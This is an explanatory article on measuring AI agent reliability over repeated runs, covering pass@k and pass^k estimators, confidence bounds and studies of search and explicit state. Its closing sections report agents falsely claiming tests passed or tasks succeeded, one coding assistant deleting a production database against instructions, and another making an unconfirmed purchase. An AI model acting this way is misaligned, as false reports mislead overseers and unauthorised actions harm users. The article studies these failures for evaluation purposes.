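Lehmann and colleagues ran each arrangement in their November comparison three times, but most papers on agents report a single run of each task, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). One successful run shows that an agent can do a task, but not how often it would succeed on repeated attempts, which matters to anyone who relies on it regularly.

### Average success, pass@k and pass^k

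Suppose an agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting state. Average success, or pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes, pass^k is p^k.

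Nobody knows p, so researchers run the task n times, count c successes, and consider every group of k runs they could pick from the n:

average success = c / n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. Suppose six of eight runs succeed and k is 4. The average success rate is 75%. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. Only two runs failed, so every group of four includes at least one success, and the estimate of pass@4 is 100%.

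Raising the average success rate to the fourth power would give 32% instead of 21%. This method overestimates reliability on average. For example, if an agent with a 50% chance of success runs a task twice, squaring its observed success rate gives 37.5% on average, but the true chance of two successes is 25%. Calculating the share of groups of runs in which every run succeeds avoids this bias.

For a whole benchmark, researchers calculate pass^k for each task and then take the mean. Raising the benchmark's overall success rate to the power k instead can give a badly wrong result. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 customer-service and office-support tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Programs checked the final databases for missing, wrong or extra changes. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%. If its chance of success had been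 66.5% on every task, it would have succeeded in all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of them. It did so on 47.5%, and succeeded in about 36% of its attempts at the other tasks.

The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B averaged 51.7%, 15 points lower, but it solved only 10.9% of tasks on all 20 attempts. It solved 89.4% at least once, so its results varied between attempts on nearly four in five tasks.

### Keeping the best of several attempts

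As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. An agent that guesses between the two doors has a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%. Pass@k is the relevant measure if somebody can discard the agent's failures, and pass^k is the relevant one if a user has to live with every result.

Discarding failures is reasonable when a failed attempt does no harm and something can recognise the successful one. An agent that succeeds only 75% of the time becomes reliable when paired with a perfect checker, because with up to four independent attempts the pair delivers a correct result 99.6% of the time. This works for a plan that VAL can test before anyone acts on it, but not when a failed attempt has already done harm, such as unlocking the wrong door.

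Without such a checker, the best score can hide large differences in reliability. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model both had a best score of 0.80 over three runs, but the Qwen model could not reproduce its result. Schema reruns its weaker ARC-AGI-3 games and counts the better score, which has a similar effect.

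### How many runs a strong claim needs

If an agent fails 1% of the time, it has a chance of 0.99^300, or about 5%, of completing 300 independent runs without a failure. An agent that does complete 300 runs without a failure therefore has a failure rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. With fewer runs, the same perfect record supports much less:

| Runs, all successful | Failure rate is below, at 95% confidence |
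|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed for the 1% claim from 300 to 473. The claim also covers only tasks like those tested. Running one task 300 times estimates the failure rate on that task, while running 300 tasks once each, drawn at random from a larger set, estimates the average failure rate over that set. Neither supports a claim about a website after its layout changes.

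Comparing two agents also takes more runs than most papers use. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, with three models and two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. WebUncertainty's 1.7-point lead over AgentOccam with Qwen-Max is smaller than this variation, although it comes from a different benchmark.

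Estimates of how often an agent's results differ between runs can vary widely. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) twice measured the share of tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had mixed results over five attempts. The share was 25% on 87 professional tasks and 46% in a separate set of runs on 50 of those tasks.

### Whether reliability rises with capability

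Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, which they took from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is how similar an agent's outcomes, actions and costs are from run to run.
- Robustness is how well it copes with failed tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results.
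- Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

They measured these with twelve metrics on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. Over 24 months of releases, the models' overall reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. The overall score leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

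Newer models broke fewer rules and reported their confidence more accurately, but their consistency improved little. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action across runs, but in a different order. Most coped well with injected tool failures, yet many did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions.

Newer models may still fail users less often than older ones, despite these results. For each task, outcome consistency is measured as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always fails and an agent that always succeeds both score 1. If an older model always fails a task and a newer one solves it in four runs out of five, the older model scores 1 and the newer one 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to separate reliability from capability. Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent needs both, and pass^k combines them.

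Other repeated-run tests show clearer gains. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had agents diagnose faults in software systems, with three runs per case. Replacing the model Luna with the stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The share solved in some runs but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so Sol's main advantage was reliability.

Sediqin and colleagues also examined public leaderboard runs on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents work at a command line. Each agent attempted 66 tasks five times. From their counts of stable and unstable passes, one can work out how many tasks each agent passed every time:

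| Model | Passed on the first run | Passed on every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 22 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 8 |

These counts leave out runs that failed for technical reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both improved on their predecessors in the number of tasks passed in every run. Claude Fable 5.1 passed six more tasks than GPT-6.1 Sol on the first run, but the number it passed in every run was four lower. Each leaderboard entry had its own harness and settings, so the table compares whole systems rather than models. The gap between passing a task once and passing it repeatedly persists in newer systems, as Astra 6.2's results on CoworkerBench showed.

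Capability on one kind of task is also a poor predictor of capability on another. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3%, while the older GPT-5.4 averaged 65.4%. Claude Opus 5 averaged 81% on retail tasks and 50% on travel bookings.

### Why a task succeeds once and fails the next time

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used OSWorld to test three possible reasons why an agent solves a task in one run and fails it in another: randomness, ambiguous instructions and plans that vary from run to run. They give the example of Agent S3 with GPT-5, which solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% all ten times.

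To remove randomness from three small models, researchers always took the most probable next token and made the models' calculations independent of other requests on the server. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Results still varied because the computer the agent was using did not behave identically each time. Making the agent reuse one plan, written from the instructions and the first screenshot, did not consistently beat ordinary random sampling either.

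They tested the other causes mostly with stronger models. The table shows pass^3:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Instructions clarified in advance | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only of failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
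| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified, with a plan drawn from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Clarified, with that plan revised after more runs | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Clarifying the instructions helped GPT-5 most, but it helped Kimi much less than a chance to correct a failed attempt. The researchers used the grading script to write the clarifications, so part of the gain comes from removing mismatches between a reasonable reading of the task and what the script required. The retries also depended on the benchmark detecting each failure, which a user might not notice.

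Plans drawn from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. Unlike the fixed plan in the randomness test, these plans included lessons from attempts the benchmark had marked as successes or failures. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that Claude did not benefit because it often worked through code, and the program that reviewed its runs could not easily detect the code's effects.

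Agents also omit steps that they can perform. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) had 12 models carry out aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, with three runs of each of 73 tasks. In 31% of the 876 combinations of model and task, some runs succeeded and others failed. For ten of the models, more than half of the steps omitted in failed runs appeared in another run of the same task by the same model. A checklist might prevent these omissions.

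### Repeated runs with search or explicit state

Few studies report pass^k for the same agent with and without search, or with and without an explicit record of the state. *GATS* comes closest, as it repeats runs on its artificial tasks. Its program never calls a language model while planning these tasks, so it produces the same plan every time.

GATS can produce the same result on every run and still fail. With a search budget of 10, it solved all 100 tasks. With a budget of 5, it solved 84%, again with no variation, so the same 16 tasks failed on every run. With a budget of 1, it solved none. All three versions would score a perfect 1 on the consistency formula of Rabanser and colleagues, but their pass^k would be 100%, 84% and 0%.

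At the larger budget, GATS solved all 100 tasks in the main results with each of three random seeds, for 300 runs without a failure. But the test is deterministic, so the second and third runs of each task had to match the first and add no evidence. If the tasks are independent samples, 100 successes put the failure rate below about 3% for tasks generated in the same way. GATS also solved all 120 tasks in a separate stress test, which included mazes whose doors lock behind the agent. On the same test, LATS solved 88.9% of tasks and ReAct 23.9%.

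The exact rules matter as much as the search. A deterministic planner that used the faulty program without the key would guess in every building. When GATS queries a language model about an unfamiliar action, it stores the prediction, so any error would also recur.

When language models are part of the search, the evidence covers average and best-attempt results. *TreeFlex* (2026) describes a research agent that navigates its own search tree. Over eight attempts per question, the agent averaged 48.8%, compared with 41.5% for ReAct. It answered 66.0% of questions correctly at least once, while ReAct did so for 56.0%. These figures don't measure how often all eight attempts succeeded.

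Part of the apparent benefit of search can also come from extra attempts. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compares a search planner, which tries up to four candidate plans, with repeated ReAct runs, using the same judge to choose among them. The search planner did better in most combinations of benchmark and model. On SWE-bench, however, repeated ReAct was slightly better with both models, for example 41.0% against 40.0% with DeepSeek-V4.

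*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) suggests that better search can make outcomes more consistent. Improving how tree-search agents select which programs to develop reduced variation more than it raised their best scores. The paper attributes this difference to proposers that keep writing nearly the same program. It also warns that some runs produce no result, and that researchers often average only the successful ones.

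*StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on explicit state over repeated runs. Its software records which phase of the work a coding agent has reached, such as planning, implementation or repair. The agent has to request each move to a new phase. If a required check such as a test command fails, the agent stays in its current phase and can see what remains to be done. The software's record covers the agent's progress through the procedure, not everything in the environment that affects its next action.

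GPT-5.5 with StateM averaged 92.1% over five runs of each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 83.1% for a public entry that used an earlier version of the same coding agent. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 424 of 445 runs succeeded, and every task succeeded at least once. The 21 failures were therefore spread over 6 to 21 tasks, so between 76% and 93% of tasks succeeded in all five runs. A later review questioned some of the successful runs, and Qin and colleagues agree that four of them should not count.

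These gains can't be credited to recording the phase alone, because Qin and colleagues had also built instructions and checks into the system after studying failures on the same benchmark. On BusinessBench, a set of office workflows, the same approach raised success from 86.1% to 91.7% on the tasks they used for development but only from 84.7% to 85.2% on new ones, with one run per task. Two of the six task families they adapted it to improved by ten points, so how much the approach helps may depend on whether its checks match the failures typical of a task.

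An accurate record could plausibly help with some common failures. Li and colleagues classed about 80% of failed runs, on average across models, as failures to recover from tool errors, unmet preconditions or unsuccessful lookups. Some agents carried on as though the action had worked. A program that updates the state only after a confirmed result would expose that mistake, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

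### Agents in everyday use

For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the early-2026 source code of 13 open coding agents. Seven, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, mainly use a sequential loop like ReAct's. Only two use tree search. Moatless Tools runs Monte Carlo tree search, and DARS-Agent runs a depth-first search in which a language model chooses between alternative actions.

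The popular agents are the sequential ones. Codex CLI had 72,000 stars on GitHub and Gemini CLI had 100,000, while Moatless Tools had 600 and DARS-Agent had 70. Stars are a rough measure of use, and Rombaut could not include Claude Code or Cursor because their code is not public. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) also describes the sequential loop as typical, and its research prototype implements the loop in 18 lines of code.

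Agents add other controls to this loop. Aider, another open agent, checks each edit for errors, runs the tests and returns any failures to the model. Qin and colleagues report that Codex and Claude Code offer planning prompts, to-do lists, files of rules or memories, and hooks that run a program at set points. They call the plans and lists "soft" because nothing forces the agent to follow them. Workflow systems such as LangGraph go further, with saved checkpoints and pauses for human approval.

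None of this evidence establishes which safeguards reduce failures in practice. Commercial computer-use agents are even harder to assess, because OSWorld scores do not measure what a company's product does before it sends a message or places an order.

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) built the coding scenarios in *AgentLens* from interviews with programmers and from summaries of consenting users' chats. The company Explyt runs such tests every night to detect changes that make its own coding agent worse. In 32 sessions with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a language model acting as judge rated the result fit for purpose in 11. It flagged unreliable checking or reporting in seven, including final reports that tests had passed when the record showed failures.

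False reports make human approval less reliable, because the person approving may see only the report. Sediqin and colleagues compared agents' claims of success with regraded results on 97 professional tasks. They confirmed false claims on 17 tasks for Claude Opus 5 and 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Public incidents show that instructions and approval steps can also fail. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Such reports do not give a failure rate because they leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but may be unacceptable if it acts alone and fails unpredictably.
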